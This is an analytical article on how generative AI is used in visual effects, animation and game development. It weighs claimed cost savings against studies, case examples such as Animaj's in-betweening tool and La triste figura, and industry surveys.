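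A few records could still mislead, because Netflix would naturally choose its successes. Better evidence would cover all its series of a similar type and budget, comparing the number of effects shots and the payments to outside suppliers before and after each series began using AI. If AI mostly makes possible shots that the budget would have ruled out, the number of shots should rise while those payments hold steady. Falling payments would suggest that AI is taking over work that suppliers used to do. Netflix could learn even more by choosing some productions at random to get the tools a few months before the others.

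In March 2026 Netflix bought InterPositive, a film technology company founded by the actor Ben Affleck, reportedly for up to $600 million. In July Sarandos described the results as "early days", according to Gerut. If AI halves the cost of a shot, Netflix would need to use it on work that would have cost $1.2 billion by conventional means to save $600 million. That is 6% of one year's $20 billion content budget, or a little over 1% of the budget each year for five years. Shots that Netflix would otherwise have dropped don't count towards the $1.2 billion, but they may help repay the investment by attracting viewers.

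### What effects artists reported

Effects artists gave a less enthusiastic account. Narayan and colleagues, most of them at Auckland University of Technology, interviewed 15 artists with credits on Hollywood blockbusters, whose experience ranged from one year to more than 25. They also analysed 26 news articles. The interviews and articles date from around the first half of 2025. The researchers identified four themes in the material: hype, efficiency and employment, actual use, and technical limits.

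The artists found AI most useful for early ideas and quick tests. One of them, Casey, used it to help decide whether to build a scene fully in 3D or to place flat images at different depths, which is much cheaper. Making that choice early kept artists from starting on the wrong approach. But Casey said that when a team liked an AI-generated concept, traditional artists had to rebuild it properly, which "created more work downstream".

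Junior artists saw little change. Executives in the news articles said AI was automating rotoscoping, but one junior, Jeremy, said, "I look at my day and I'm still rotoing." The researchers concluded that the benefits went mainly to supervisors and senior artists, who choose between approaches. Artists also have to interpret vague requests from directors, and Ellis gave the example "Make it cooler but warmer." Because of copyright, their employers did not let them put a film's material into public models.

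The study helps explain why a tool that makes impressive video may still save little, but it did not measure hours or costs. Its sample of fifteen people cannot represent the whole industry, and many of those the researchers approached declined to take part because they were so frustrated with working conditions. Its main finding, that productions rarely use AI for finished pictures, is dated. *The Eternaut* and *House of David* were already exceptions in 2025, and Netflix has since reported that it uses generative AI most in post-production.

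### Suppliers and the fixed-price bid

Under a fixed-price bid, a supplier can lose what it saves with AI if the client asks for more versions because the tools are faster. Jeff Shapiro, Eyeline's chief executive, told TheWrap that there was sometimes "too much choice". For example, a supplier might allow 100 hours for a shot and need only 50 with AI, but three more versions at 15 hours each would bring the total to 95. Some changes could take longer than before, because a flat generated picture has no layers to adjust. Suppliers therefore have good reason to write a limit on versions into the contract.

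Netflix is well placed to negotiate lower prices in the next round of bids. Through Eyeline it knows roughly what a shot costs with AI, so an outside supplier cannot easily charge the old price and keep the savings. A client can also do without the supplier. On *Moses*, AI artists worked on the soundstage and showed the cast nearly finished sequences during filming.

Christopher Nichols of Chaos, which makes rendering software, expects "fewer artists per project but more projects in general". If each project needs 40% fewer artists, the number of projects has to rise by two-thirds to employ the same number of people. Shots that were too expensive without AI add some work, but a building collapse that takes ten days with AI provides only a small fraction of the work that a conventional team would have had on the same shot.

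## Animation: which stages are being automated

An animation studio has to make every frame itself, so AI could in principle affect a larger share of the budget than in live-action film. Studios and researchers are trying it at every stage from storyboards to lip-sync. The best measurements are of hours saved on the movement between key frames, not of the cost of a finished episode.

### Storyboards, design and backgrounds

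Image and text models can draft a storyboard or a character design in minutes, but someone has to choose among the drafts and make them consistent. For *AnimAgents*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) interviewed six creative directors and six independent animators. The interviewees said that AI tools gave them far too much material, which they had to sort by hand, and that they often lost track of earlier decisions.

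The researchers then built a system in which one AI agent coordinates four others and files their work on separate boards for ideas, script, design and storyboard. Sixteen professionals rated it higher than a single agent for coordination and consistency. When four creators used it for a week, it made commercial studio work more efficient but had limits for original projects. The ratings don't show how many hours a studio would save.

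The design of minor props is easier to automate. In January 2024, Hank Driskill of the animation and effects company Cinesite gave the example of a trash can in the corner of a scene, for which an artist might generate a thousand designs and pick one (Hogg, 2024, *Putting the AI in the Animation Industry*). Reviewing a thousand designs at five seconds each would take almost an hour and a half, so it would be more practical to generate twenty.

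Backgrounds suit image models because a single still painting can be used for a whole shot while the characters move in front of it. The painting must match the layout's perspective and show the same room as the previous shot. Netflix Japan used generated backgrounds throughout *The Dog and the Boy* (2023), a three-minute short made with Wit Studio and the AI company rinna. Artists drew the layouts and corrected the model's pictures. Netflix called the film an experiment to help an industry short of workers, and many artists criticised the company for that explanation. Netflix did not announce any savings in time or money.

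Toei Animation used software from the Japanese company Preferred Networks to turn photographs into anime-style pictures for its experimental short *URVAN* (2021). The two companies said this cut the preparatory work on backgrounds to about a sixth. Artists still had to finish the paintings, so the total work on each background fell by a smaller proportion.

### In-betweens and colouring in drawn animation

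The simplest AI method for producing in-betweens estimates how far each part of the picture moves between two key frames, then shifts it part of the way. If a character's hand is low in one key frame and high in the next, three in-betweens would show it a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the way up.

Matching points from one frame to the next works fairly well on filmed footage, where skin and cloth have plenty of detail. *SketchKeyAnime* (2026) explains that drawn animation has large areas of flat colour, sharp outlines and exaggerated changes of pose. When software matches the wrong points, it produces broken lines, misaligned shapes and "ghosts", where the same arm appears faintly in two places.

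Large movements also tend to follow curves. If a straight arm swings through 90 degrees and the software moves the hand in a straight line, the arm is 29% too short at the halfway point. An animator would draw the hand on an arc without thinking about it.

When a character turns from left profile to right, neither key frame shows the front of the face, so the software has nothing to shift. A video generation model can create the missing view from the two key frames, which it uses as the first and last frames of a video. It starts the frames between them as random noise and refines them into a plausible movement, using what it learned from other videos about how heads turn.

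*Workflow-friendly Anime In-betweening Using Video Generation Models* (2026), a conference talk, reported that video generation models handle turning movements better than methods that interpolate lines, but that their output doesn't meet the technical standards of anime production. It proposed a way to make the frames meet those standards.

Those standards matter at the next stage, colouring. Painters use a "paint bucket" tool and a sheet of approved colours to fill areas that lines completely enclose, as *DACoN* (2025) describes. If a generated outline has a one-pixel gap, the colour of a sleeve can spill into the background, so a frame that looks fine on screen may still need repair before painters can colour it.

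*DACoN* automates colouring by comparing each enclosed area in a new drawing with areas in coloured reference drawings. It uses a vision model that can recognise parts such as hair or a hand even in line art, so it can match a sleeve between drawings after the arm has moved. More reference drawings improve the results, probably because one drawing seldom shows every side of a character.

Anime is also unusual material for a video model. Much of the picture stays still while a mouth or an arm moves, and *AniMatrix* (2026), which presents a model built for anime, found that training on such footage can teach a model unnatural movement. Standard measures of image quality can't distinguish normal features of anime, such as bands of flat colour, from real defects, which makes quality checks hard to automate.

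In-betweens and colouring together take only about 7% of an ordinary episode's budget, so even a perfect tool for automating them would save little. Low piece rates weaken the case for AI further. A studio pays about ¥225 for an in-between, which is 11 minutes' pay at Tokyo's minimum wage, so a generated drawing that takes 11 minutes to correct saves no money.

### Moving computer-animated characters

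In computer animation, a key frame is a pose of a 3D model. Ordinary software such as Autodesk's Maya already uses a mathematical curve to generate the movement from one key frame to the next, but the result is often too smooth. Pocoyo, the small boy in a long-running preschool series, holds a pose and then snaps to the next one. "If Pocoyo is animated smoothly, he's not Pocoyo anymore," Sixte de Vauplane told Cartoon Brew. He runs Animaj, the French company that bought the character in 2023.

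Animators therefore spend much of their time adding extra poses and adjusting curves by hand. Animaj's researchers trained a neural network to do more of this (Raël, Boucher and Lhermitte, 2026, *Adaptive Interpolation-Synthesis for Motion In-Betweening on Keyframe-Based Animation*). For each frame, and for each of the controls that move the character, the network combines two predictions:

blend = (1 − α) × previous key frame + α × next key frame

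final value = (1 − β) × blend + β × new value

The network outputs α, β and the new value, with α and β between 0 and 1. Suppose a hand rises from 20 cm to 80 cm. Early in the movement, the network might output an α of 0.1 and a β of 0, which puts the hand at 26 cm, close to the first pose. Just before the end, it might output an α of 0.9, giving a blend of 74 cm, and a new value of 90 cm. With β at 0.75, the hand goes to 86 cm, slightly past its target, and can then settle back. Simple blending can't produce this kind of overshoot, which animators use to make a movement lively.

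Most of the benefit came from choosing the blend well. In scenes with key frames from real productions, the average error was 1.77 with both predictions, 1.86 with blending alone and 32.70 when the network predicted every pose from scratch. Anton Raël, one of the researchers, said in an interview published by Animaj (2026) that the team had struggled with predicting poses from scratch until it realised that most poses are mixtures of the key frames around them.

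The choice of training examples mattered too. The researchers trained the network on 8.5 hours of hand-made animation of one character, hiding most of the frames and having the network fill them in. When they hid frames at random, the network couldn't predict when the character should snap from one pose to the next, so it learned to move the character smoothly between poses instead. They got sharper movement by leaving visible the frames where the character moved least, which are more likely to be key frames.

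Two professional animators from another studio then filled in 70.2 seconds of animation from finished key frames. The work took 289 minutes by hand and 83 minutes, or 71% less, when the network made a first version and the animators corrected it. The test was small, and the company that developed the tool ran it. But the animators worked to production quality, and the 83 minutes include their corrections, which many claims about AI leave out.

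An earlier Animaj tool helps create the key frames by turning a storyboard artist's sketches into 3D poses. It was trained on more than 300,000 pairs of sketches and poses from four seasons of *Pocoyo*. According to Animaj (2024), one animator needed more than 14 hours to make a two-minute scene by hand and just over six with the tool. The animator did the manual version first, so some of the time saved probably came from already knowing the scene.

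Both tools produce poses that an animator can edit, so mistakes are easy to fix. But each character needs its own model. De Vauplane said setting one up takes about 24 hours, not counting the years of animation that went into the training data for *Pocoyo*. When the researchers trained a separate network for a second character, it captured the general style and typical poses but sometimes failed at details such as hair or clothing that keeps moving after the body stops.

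At the same rate of saving, a seven-minute episode would need about 20 fewer hours of in-betweening, which would save about $1,000 at a hypothetical wage of $50 an hour. Episodes with several characters on screen would save more, but Animaj also has to pay its research team, so it benefits most by making many episodes. It publishes new videos on YouTube every week and uses the tools on *Pocoyo*, *Maya the Bee* and *Ozzy Fox*, a new series made with Disney Jr.

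### From rough animation to finished pictures

*Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, a short by the former Pixar artist Connie He and researchers at Google DeepMind, used AI mainly to replace conventional lighting and rendering, the stage after animation. Animators made rough 2D or 3D animation, which video and image models turned into painterly images.

Google's *How animators and AI researchers made ‘Dear Upstairs Neighbors’* reports that the team first tried written prompts. The results looked like the heroine, Ada, but her movements were random and often bizarre. A prompt couldn't specify the timing of a facial expression or the rhythm of sleepy fingers on a keyboard. The models could follow the animators' timing when given rough animation as a guide.

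The researchers also trained the models further on the film's own concept art. Ada has a tuft of hair and a bun that must always show in her outline and never cover her face. No solid 3D shape can do this from every angle, but the trained model changed the hair as her head turned. Every finished shot took more than one attempt and repeated review, and the team built tools to correct part of a picture without regenerating the whole shot.

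In No Film School's *Exploring the Hybrid AI and Animation Workflow Behind This Standout Short*, He was asked whether the method saved time and answered that "the goal was never to save time". Google researchers developed new software for individual shots in the film, which few studios could afford. The film shows that AI can produce a style that would be extremely hard to animate by hand, but it provides little evidence about costs.

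Arcana Labs is planning an animated family feature called *The Furry Wild West*. Artists will write the script and design the characters, storyboards and shots, and AI will add the movement between still pictures (Cheng, *AI Studio Arcana Labs to Produce Family Animated Feature*, August 2026). The company presents this as a limited use of AI, but movement is a large part of the work on an animated film, so automating it could still affect many jobs.

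Netflix set up INKubator, an animation studio, in March 2026 to make shorts and specials with generative AI. Outlook Respawn's *Netflix's INKubator* (2026) reports that the studio has been hiring computer artists and engineers, and predicts faster and cheaper production. Netflix spoke of giving artists new tools alongside traditional methods, and said that films from its main animation studio would continue to use traditional techniques. As of May, it planned to make INKubator's smaller works in addition to its features.

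Lip-sync is easier to automate. Software divides recorded dialogue into sounds and chooses a mouth shape for each. De Vauplane said that Nvidia's Audio2Face, a lip-sync program for 3D faces, first made him wonder whether games technology could work in animation. Automated lip-sync can save a lot of work on a dialogue-heavy computer-animated film, but much less in limited animation, where a character may have only three mouth shapes and the artists redraw only the mouth.

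### Labour shortages and low budgets in Japan

Japanese companies usually attribute their interest in AI to a shortage of workers. Japan produces about 300 anime titles a year and the market has more than doubled in a decade, according to News On Japan's *AI Tools Sweep Into Anime Production* (2026), which also followed a 1.5-second shot through several rounds of drawing and correction.

*Twins Hinahima*, a television anime broadcast in March 2025, used AI more widely than *The Dog and the Boy*. Its producers, Frontier Works and KaKa Creation, said AI helped with more than 95% of the shots, and artists corrected the results. The figure includes every shot in which AI was used, whether it drew the whole picture or only part of the background, so it doesn't measure AI's share of the work. The producers did not say how much money they saved.

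Toei Animation told investors in 2025 that it planned to use AI, working again with Preferred Networks, for storyboards, colouring, in-betweens and backgrounds. The plans covered nearly every stage where AI might help. Toei has more money for research than most anime studios, so it could probably develop tools that a small subcontractor would have to buy.

Staff shortages explain some of these uses better than others. Studios are often shortest of key animators, who take years to train, and automating in-betweens doesn't add to their number. It may even reduce it later, since beginners often learn by drawing in-betweens. Generated backgrounds help a studio that can't find painters, but they don't ease a shortage of animators who can draw fight scenes.

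Low budgets are also a strong motive for using AI, because more than half of lead studios lose money on production fees alone. Low pay may also worsen the staff shortage, since an in-betweener who earns far less than the minimum wage has good reason to leave. Studios are therefore probably responding to both problems. Those that mainly lack people would use AI to meet deadlines or take on another series, and those that mainly lack money would use the savings to cover their losses, so neither group would necessarily put more drawings into an important scene.

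### Making *La triste figura*

AI generated nearly all the footage in *La triste figura*, a Spanish short released in September 2026. The film retells Don Quixote's charge at the windmills in 11 minutes and 120 shots. The studio Contanimation Films produced it with Magnific, the company that supplied the AI tools. Three studio staff and seven outside collaborators took twelve weeks to make it, according to Reason Why's *Este corto sobre Don Quijote se ha creado con Magnific* (2026).

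For Magnific Originals' first generative AI animation, an artist drew the storyboard by hand, and the team made model sheets to fix the characters' clothes, proportions and expressions. They then wrote prompts, mostly in Spanish, and generated about 1,200 clips to get the 120 shots they used (Galán, 2026, *Magnific Originals debuta en la animación generativa con IA*). They had to throw away hundreds of clips and try again because capes appeared on the wrong side, swords doubled and the windmill blades bent as they turned.

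Such mistakes are rare in conventional computer animation, where a cape stays where the modeller attached it. A video model has no fixed 3D costume to follow, so it redraws the character for each clip, guided by the reference pictures, and may put the cape on the left in one shot and on the right in the next. The animator can't move the cape the way they could adjust one of Animaj's editable poses, and often has to generate the clip again.

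The team also rejected synthetic voices, which handled both the drama and Cervantes's vocabulary poorly. Two voice actors played Don Quixote and Sancho Panza. The composer combined traditional methods with AI.

The project generated ten clips for every shot, but the extra clips may not have been the main expense. If each clip took ten minutes to prompt, wait for and check, all 1,200 would take 200 hours, or five weeks for one person. Ten people working full-time for twelve weeks would put in 120 person-weeks, or one per shot. The collaborators may have worked much less than that, but there was clearly a lot to do besides generating video. Magnific had good reason to make the process look easy, so the faults that came out are more believable than a simple success story would have been.

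Other film-makers have needed even more attempts. One told ASIFA-East, an American animation society, that a usable shot often takes 20 to 30. At that rate, *La triste figura* would have needed 2,400 to 3,600 clips. Spencer reported in *How I Created a Self-Directed Animated Short While Maintaining Authorship* spending about nine months on a two-minute film made partly with AI.

Generating spare shots also changes how a studio controls its budget. Animation producers normally approve a timed version of the storyboard, called an animatic, and then avoid changing the story, because every frame they animate and later cut is wasted money. The consultant Nick Dorra says AI makes the process closer to live action (Dorra, *What Many Studios Misunderstand About AI Tools*). A director can collect extra material and choose from it in the edit. This gives the director more freedom, but the hours spent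 generating and watching unused clips reduce the net saving.

### What the claimed savings measure

In September 2026 Nikola Todorovic, co-founder of the AI toolmaker Flow Studio, said the company could cut production costs by 95% (Dean, 2026, *We can cut production costs by 95%*), compared with Katzenberg's 90%. The tests at Animaj found smaller savings, and only on particular tasks.

| Reported saving | What it applies to | Basis | Source |
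|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Production costs | A toolmaker's claim | Dean |
| 71% | Animators' time on in-betweening | 70.2 seconds, two animators | Raël and colleagues |
| 67% | Animators' time on in-betweening | Animaj's earlier tests | European Animation Journal's *Animaj unveils motion in betweening tool* (2025) |
| About 57% | Time to animate a scene from sketches | Two minutes, one animator | Animaj |

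Even if AI cut every item in a film's budget by 71%, the film would still cost almost six times as much as Todorovic's figure implies. In practice the saving would be far smaller. If in-betweening took 15% of a computer-animated episode's budget, cutting its cost by 71% would save less than 11% of the total, and added costs of 3% would reduce the saving to less than 8%. The 15% is illustrative because Animaj has not published a budget.

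A small team may make a short for 5% of what a large studio would charge. AI can account for some of that difference, but much of it can also come from a simpler story, lower wages and fewer managers. Measuring AI's contribution would require comparing the costs of making the same film with and without AI, at the same quality, and no such comparison exists for *La triste figura*.

Animaj comes closest to saying that it spends its savings on better work. When it launched its sketching tool, it promised higher quality "within the same timeframes and budgets", according to Señal News' *Animaj launches AI tool that turns rough sketches into fully-rendered 3D animations*. In Animaj's *Behind Ozzy Fox*, de Vauplane wrote that every hour the tools save goes into "craft, performance and storytelling". He gave no figures and named no scene that received the extra hours. None of the other productions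 has reported moving money to its key scenes either.

An anime studio could, in theory, spend its savings from AI on more layouts and key frames. If AI took over in-betweens and colouring in Fuzi's ordinary episode and added costs equal to 3% of the budget, the net saving would be about ¥1.2 million. Layouts and key frames cost ¥6 million, so the studio could buy about 20% more of them. If it used all the extra drawings in one fight or emotional scene, viewers might well notice the difference. But the production committee would have to let the studio keep the money, and key animators would need time to do the work.

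## Games: what studios use AI for and what it saves

Games make heavier demands on generated art than films do, because players can look at it from any side and the computer has far less time to draw it. Pixar can spend hours on a frame, while a game that runs at 60 frames a second has less than 17 milliseconds, in which it must also respond to the player and move everything else in the scene.

Code and testing are large costs too, and the amount of testing grows quickly with the size of a game. A game with 20 weapons, 30 kinds of enemy and 10 levels has 6,000 combinations, which take 500 hours to test at five minutes each. A 21st weapon adds 300 combinations and 25 hours. Many studios update their games for years, so they keep paying for new content and for checks that it hasn't broken the old content.

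### Concept art, textures and 3D models

Image models can produce concept art, the pictures a team uses to agree on how a character or place should look. Mistakes matter less in concept art because players may never see it. *『紅の砂漠』のPearl Abyss、AI活用を拡大へ* (松本, 2026) reports that the Korean company Pearl Abyss told investors in November 2026 that it was using AI to try out concepts for its forthcoming game *DokeV*. The company also planned to automate more repetitive work and testing. But before anyone can build a 3D character from a generated picture, an artist has to make sure the front, side and back views agree and fix any details that don't make sense, such as a coat strap that leads nowhere.

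A texture is a flat picture, of bricks for example, that software wraps round a 3D surface such as a wall. To cover a long wall, it has to repeat without a visible join. It also has to be free of shadows, because if an image model paints one under each brick, it will still be there when the player walks past with a lamp. Games usually combine several matching pictures for one surface, one for colour and others for roughness or bumps, so an artist who corrects one may have to correct them all.

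3D models can need still more repair. A generator may build a convincing barrel out of 500,000 triangles when the game can handle only 5,000. The barrel also needs a simple invisible shape that stops the player walking through it, and less detailed versions to display when it is far away. A horse needs all of this plus a skeleton with joints that bend properly. Software can also do some of these jobs, but AI is likely to save a larger share of the work on scenery than on characters.

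### Voices and dialogue

*Arc Raiders*, an online shooter that the Swedish studio Embark released in October 2025, uses synthetic speech for some of its lines. Embark paid actors for recordings that let software imitate their voices, so the studio can type a new line and have the software speak it. Many of the synthetic lines are short calls that name an item or place, which players use to alert teammates.

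Such lines are awkward to record because each update may need only a few of them. Suppose an update adds 20 names in ten languages, and an actor in each language charges at least $1,000 for a session. The studio pays at least $10,000 for 200 very short recordings, or $120,000 a year with monthly updates. With synthetic voices, it pays the actors whatever they have agreed, plus someone to correct the pronunciation and choose the best reading. These figures are invented, and Embark has not said what it saves. Synthetic speech is harder to use in a long emotional scene, which is why the makers of *La triste figura* hired actors instead. The use of actors' voices in AI was the main issue in the American game actors' strike of 2024–25.

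Text models can write dozens of remarks for a guard to mutter as the player passes. A writer then has to check them against everything that may already have happened in the game, since the guard shouldn't praise a king the player has killed. Some games generate dialogue during play, so no writer can read it first. The studio has to test what kinds of things the model might say, which could take longer than writing the lines.

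### Code and testing

AI coding tools can write new functions and look for the causes of bugs. Programmers still have to test the results in the full game, because code that works in isolation may lower the frame rate, corrupt saved progress or leave two players' computers with different records of who shot first.

Rod Humble, chief executive of Megastructure and a game developer since 1990, has automated much more. He described his system in a debate at a San Francisco conference, covered by Feld (2026) in *GamesBeat Next*. AI agents write features, a "swarm" of other agents tests them, and a separate system releases them automatically. The software that coordinates the agents took six months of full-time work with coding agents. Humble called it the hardest thing he had ever done and advised other developers not to build their own. Those six months are part of k, the added costs in the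 formula for net saving, and a company that makes one small game might never recover that cost.

Luke Dicken, who used to run AI at the publisher Take-Two Interactive, said at the same event that studios were burning through money by chasing each new tool. He expected the industry to agree on a common set of tools within three to five years. If he is right, studios that wait will avoid some of the cost but will miss the savings in the meantime.

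Publishers have long wanted to automate testing. In 2022 Matt Booty, then head of Xbox Game Studios, imagined running 10,000 copies of a game overnight with an AI bot playing each one, according to VGC's *Square Enix says it wants generative AI to be doing 70%*. Eight hours would produce 80,000 hours of play, about 40 years of work for a full-time tester. If each copy reported one possible fault and each report took two minutes to check, one person would need about eight weeks to go through the results. Software can group duplicate reports, but a person still has to decide which of the rest are worth fixing.

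Playtesting bots are better at finding bugs, such as holes in the floor, than at judging whether a fight is fun. Tadhg Kelly, a consultant who moderated the debate between Humble and Dicken, mentioned a team that had left so much of its playtesting to AI agents that no one on the team had looked at the game.

Square Enix, the Japanese publisher of *Final Fantasy*, has set the clearest target, which is to automate 70% of its testing and debugging tasks by the end of 2027. More than ten researchers and engineers from the company and the University of Tokyo are working on it. If testing were 10% of a game's development budget, cutting its cost by 70% would save 7% of the budget, before the cost of tools and checking. The actual saving could be smaller, because the remaining 30% of tasks may include the hardest ones. But publishers often hire outside companies or temporary staff to test games,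 so they can reduce spending more easily by automating testing than by saving salaried artists' time.

### Surveys of AI use

The Game Developers Conference, an annual industry event, surveyed more than 2,300 people for its *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026) and found that 36% used generative AI in their jobs. The rate was 30% at game studios and 58% at publishing companies, support teams and marketing and public relations firms. Among upper management, 47% used it, compared with 29% of the people below them. The next table shows what the AI users did with it. The last column multiplies each figure by 36% to estimate the share of everyone surveyed.

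| Task | Share of AI users | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Research or brainstorming | 81% | 29% |
| Email, scheduling and other daily tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Help with code | 47% | 17% |
| Prototyping | 35% | 13% |
| Testing and debugging | 22% | 8% |
| Making assets | 19% | 7% |
| Features that players use directly | 5% | 2% |

Only about one respondent in fourteen used AI to make assets. Most use was for office work and early ideas, where working faster may have little effect on what a game costs. People answered the survey around the end of 2025, so the figures are already somewhat old. Its list of tools also left out Claude Code, a coding agent that several respondents wrote in.

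Of the respondents, 54% lived in the United States, and GDC acknowledged that North America and Western Europe were over-represented. The stated margin of error of three percentage points doesn't account for this over-representation, or for the possibility that people with strong opinions were more likely to reply.

In GDC's survey, 52% of respondents thought generative AI was harming the games industry, compared with 18% in the 2024 survey and 30% in the 2025 one. Only 7% thought the effect was positive. Artists were the most negative, at 64%, while executives were more favourable than most. GDC had changed its survey and warned against comparing most results with earlier years, so part of the rise may come from asking different people, but that probably doesn't explain the whole increase from 18% to 52%.

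In early 2026, 29% of developers surveyed by the research firm Omdia and the Game Developer Collective, a panel of developers, said they used generative AI, down from 36% a year earlier but up from 24% in the second half of 2024 (Outlook Respawn, *Survey Indicates Falling Generative AI Use Among Game Developers*, 2026). *Developers are ditching generative AI* (Smith, 2026) reports that the share who expected AI to cut costs fell from about 27% to 21%, while the share who expected it to raise them grew. Smith suggests that developers had discovered hidden work, such as quality control and legal checks. That is plausible, but the fall in use alone doesn't establish the reason.

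The fall could also be partly chance. If each round of the survey had only 300 respondents, two samples from an unchanged population could easily differ by seven percentage points. The panel's 12-point rise the previous year was unusually large, so the 2025 figure may have been too high.

Other surveys found much higher use, largely because they measured different things.

| Survey | Share using AI | What the survey counted | Source |
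|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia and Game Developer Collective, early 2026 | 29% | Developers who use generative AI | Outlook Respawn |
| GDC, 2026 | 36% | People who use it in their own jobs | GDC |
| Japanese industry association | 51% | Companies that use it, out of 54 | Outlook Respawn |
| GDC, 2026 | 52% | People whose company or department uses it | GDC |
| Harris Poll for Google Cloud, 2025 | 87% | Developers who use AI agents, out of 615 in five countries | Outlook Respawn |

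The two GDC rows come from the same respondents, of whom 36% said they use generative AI themselves and 52% said their company uses it. The company figure nearly matches the Japanese one, which also measures use by companies. A company with 500 employees may count as a user even if only one team uses AI. The Harris Poll is less reliable as an estimate for the whole industry because Google Cloud, which sells AI services, paid for it.

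People may also hide their use of AI. One designer in California told GDC that they never tell anyone how they use it, for fear of a backlash. About 16% of respondents worked at companies that banned AI and 6% at companies that required it, so some employees have a reason to underreport their use and others to overreport it.

### AI disclosures on Steam

Since January 2024, Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, has required developers to disclose their use of generative AI on a game's store page. By mid-2025, nearly 8,000 games disclosed it, up from about 1,000 a year earlier, according to an analysis by Totally Human in VGC's *Steam games disclosing generative AI use ‘are up 800%’ this year* (2025). Of the games released so far that year, 20% disclosed using it.

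The share of new Steam games that disclose AI use has kept rising. The blogger fragwyz (2026) checked the store pages of all 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026 for *Three years of AI on Steam*. About 7% of new games disclosed AI use in February 2024, and roughly one in three did by mid-2026. In one week of June 2026, 120 of more than 300 new games did, according to PC Gamer's *Steam Week in Review*. The share was lower at that month's Steam Next Fest, a showcase of demos for forthcoming games. *Steam Next Fest sees one in five demos labeled for generative AI* (Çelebi, 2026) reported that 1,704 of 8,700 demos disclosed it, though some developers may not have completed their disclosures yet.

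Use is even higher among the most popular games on Roblox, a platform where people make games for one another. Roblox reported that the makers of over 80 of its 100 games with the most hours played were using AI in October 2026 to work faster (Takahashi (2026), *Roblox says more than 80% of its top 100 games used AI*). This is the most recent of the figures, but "used AI" could mean anything from one short script to most of a game. Roblox also offers AI tools to its creators, so it benefits from showing that successful games use them.

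Steam's figure can rise while Omdia's falls because Steam counts games and Omdia counts people. In Steam's figure, a hobbyist's first game counts as much as *Call of Duty*, which thousands of people work on. If small developers start using AI and release many games, the share of games with an AI disclosure will rise quickly even if few people in the industry use AI.

The disclosures also miss a lot. In January 2026 Valve narrowed the rule to AI content that ships with the game or appears in its marketing, and *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026) notes that AI-powered development tools no longer count. A studio whose programmers write all their code with AI therefore doesn't have to disclose this. SteamDB's *AI Content Disclosed* explains that the tracking site gives a game whose only use of AI is one generated advertisement the same tag as other games that disclose AI.

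Some studios disclose more AI use than Valve requires. Crystal Dynamics put an AI disclosure on its *Tomb Raider* remake while describing the content of the finished game as "human-crafted". According to *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds*, Valve's new rule would not require a disclosure in that case. In fragwyz's data, 22% of the AI games with significant revenue added their disclosure after release, mostly around the time of the rule change.

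Even so, new games with an AI disclosure account for 64% of the growth in monthly releases between the period before the rule and mid-2026. Their number rose from 13 a month to 530, while the number without a disclosure rose from about 1,030 to 1,320. Some of the AI games would have existed without AI, perhaps with bought artwork, so AI didn't necessarily cause all of the growth.

Most of these games, like most Steam games, earn almost nothing. The median game with any reviews makes about $300, by fragwyz's rough estimate, and games that disclose AI reach 100 reviews only 55% as often as others. The analyst also compared the disclosures of 138 successful AI games with those of 400 that had failed. AI art was mentioned by 72% of the failures and 57% of the successes. AI voices were mentioned by 24% of the successes and 8% of the failures, and the successes were also three times as likely to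 mention translation. Games with larger budgets tend to have more dialogue and come out in more languages, so they have more use for AI voices and translation, and the difference doesn't mean that AI voices make a game sell.

Disclosing AI use on Steam may reduce a game's sales. The data firm Game Oracle studied 9,879 games from 2025 and found that games that disclosed AI use got about 53% fewer reviews than comparable games that didn't, according to PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam*. *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic, 2026) found more AI-related complaints in negative reviews of games with the disclosure, but the difference could have been due to chance. A studio that expects $1 million in sales and saves $50,000 on art would lose the entire saving if the disclosure put off one buyer in twenty.

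### Small teams and large publishers

Budget pressure might push both small and large companies towards AI. A small team could use it to add art or voices it couldn't otherwise afford, while a large publisher could use it to try to slow the growth of a budget that already runs to hundreds of millions of dollars.

Some small developers say AI lets them make things they otherwise couldn't. An executive at a young Californian studio told GDC that AI let the team achieve more than it could have without it, and a solo developer in Germany said that not making the game at all would be worse than using AI. For a developer with $20,000, commissioning 100 illustrations at $200 each would use up the whole budget, leaving nothing for the rest of the game. If the developer uses AI instead, no artist loses a commission, because the developer could not have afforded to pay for the illustrations. The same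 applies to effects shots that a production would have dropped without AI.

Other small developers limit their use of AI despite having little money. A solo developer in Washington State told GDC that they couldn't compete without some AI but refused to put its output in a game. The owner of a Norwegian studio had no use for tools that make assets, because the team enjoys making the game.

AI played only a small part in the low-budget success of *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*. The game came out in April 2025 with a few AI-generated textures, which players noticed. Its studio, Sandfall Interactive, replaced them within days and said they were placeholders left in by mistake. That December, the Indie Game Awards withdrew two prizes from the game because their rules banned generative AI. Placeholders let designers try out a level before the art is ready, but the studio still has to pay for the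 final textures, so they can't explain the low budget. Pearl Abyss also left AI placeholders in *Crimson Desert*, and PC Gamer noted that the game still sold millions of copies in 2026.

Activision, the publisher of *Call of Duty*, disclosed in early 2025 that the developers of *Call of Duty: Black Ops 6* had used generative AI for some of the game's assets. When *Black Ops 7* came out that November, players complained that some of its calling cards, small pictures that players collect and display, looked like AI imitations of Studio Ghibli's films. Activision said that AI tools supported its teams and that people still led the creative work.

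Using AI to make calling cards would save Activision very little. Davis_Kingsley estimated that a card illustration costs $200 to $1,000. At that price, 500 calling cards would cost $100,000 to $500,000, or at most 0.25% of a $200 million development budget. AI would have to speed up a lot of code, animation and level design to make much difference to the budget of a game that size.

Other large publishers have broader plans. VGC reported that Electronic Arts (EA) has pressed its staff to use AI for "just about everything" and that some find this difficult. EA has strong financial reasons to look for savings, because in September 2025 it agreed to a $55 billion buyout that relied on $20 billion of debt.

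The Korean publisher Krafton is a counterexample, because it is investing in AI while business is good. On an earnings call in November 2026, its chief executive, Kim Chang-han, said that the steady performance of its shooter *PUBG* supported its work on new games and AI, according to 곽 (2026), in *[컨콜] 크래프톤 "펍지·신작·AI 세 영역 모두 성과*. Krafton has released its own language model, Raon, and plans further models for games and new businesses. Its life simulation *inZOI* lets players generate content. Kim gave no figure for savings, and some of this spending is for products Krafton intends to sell.

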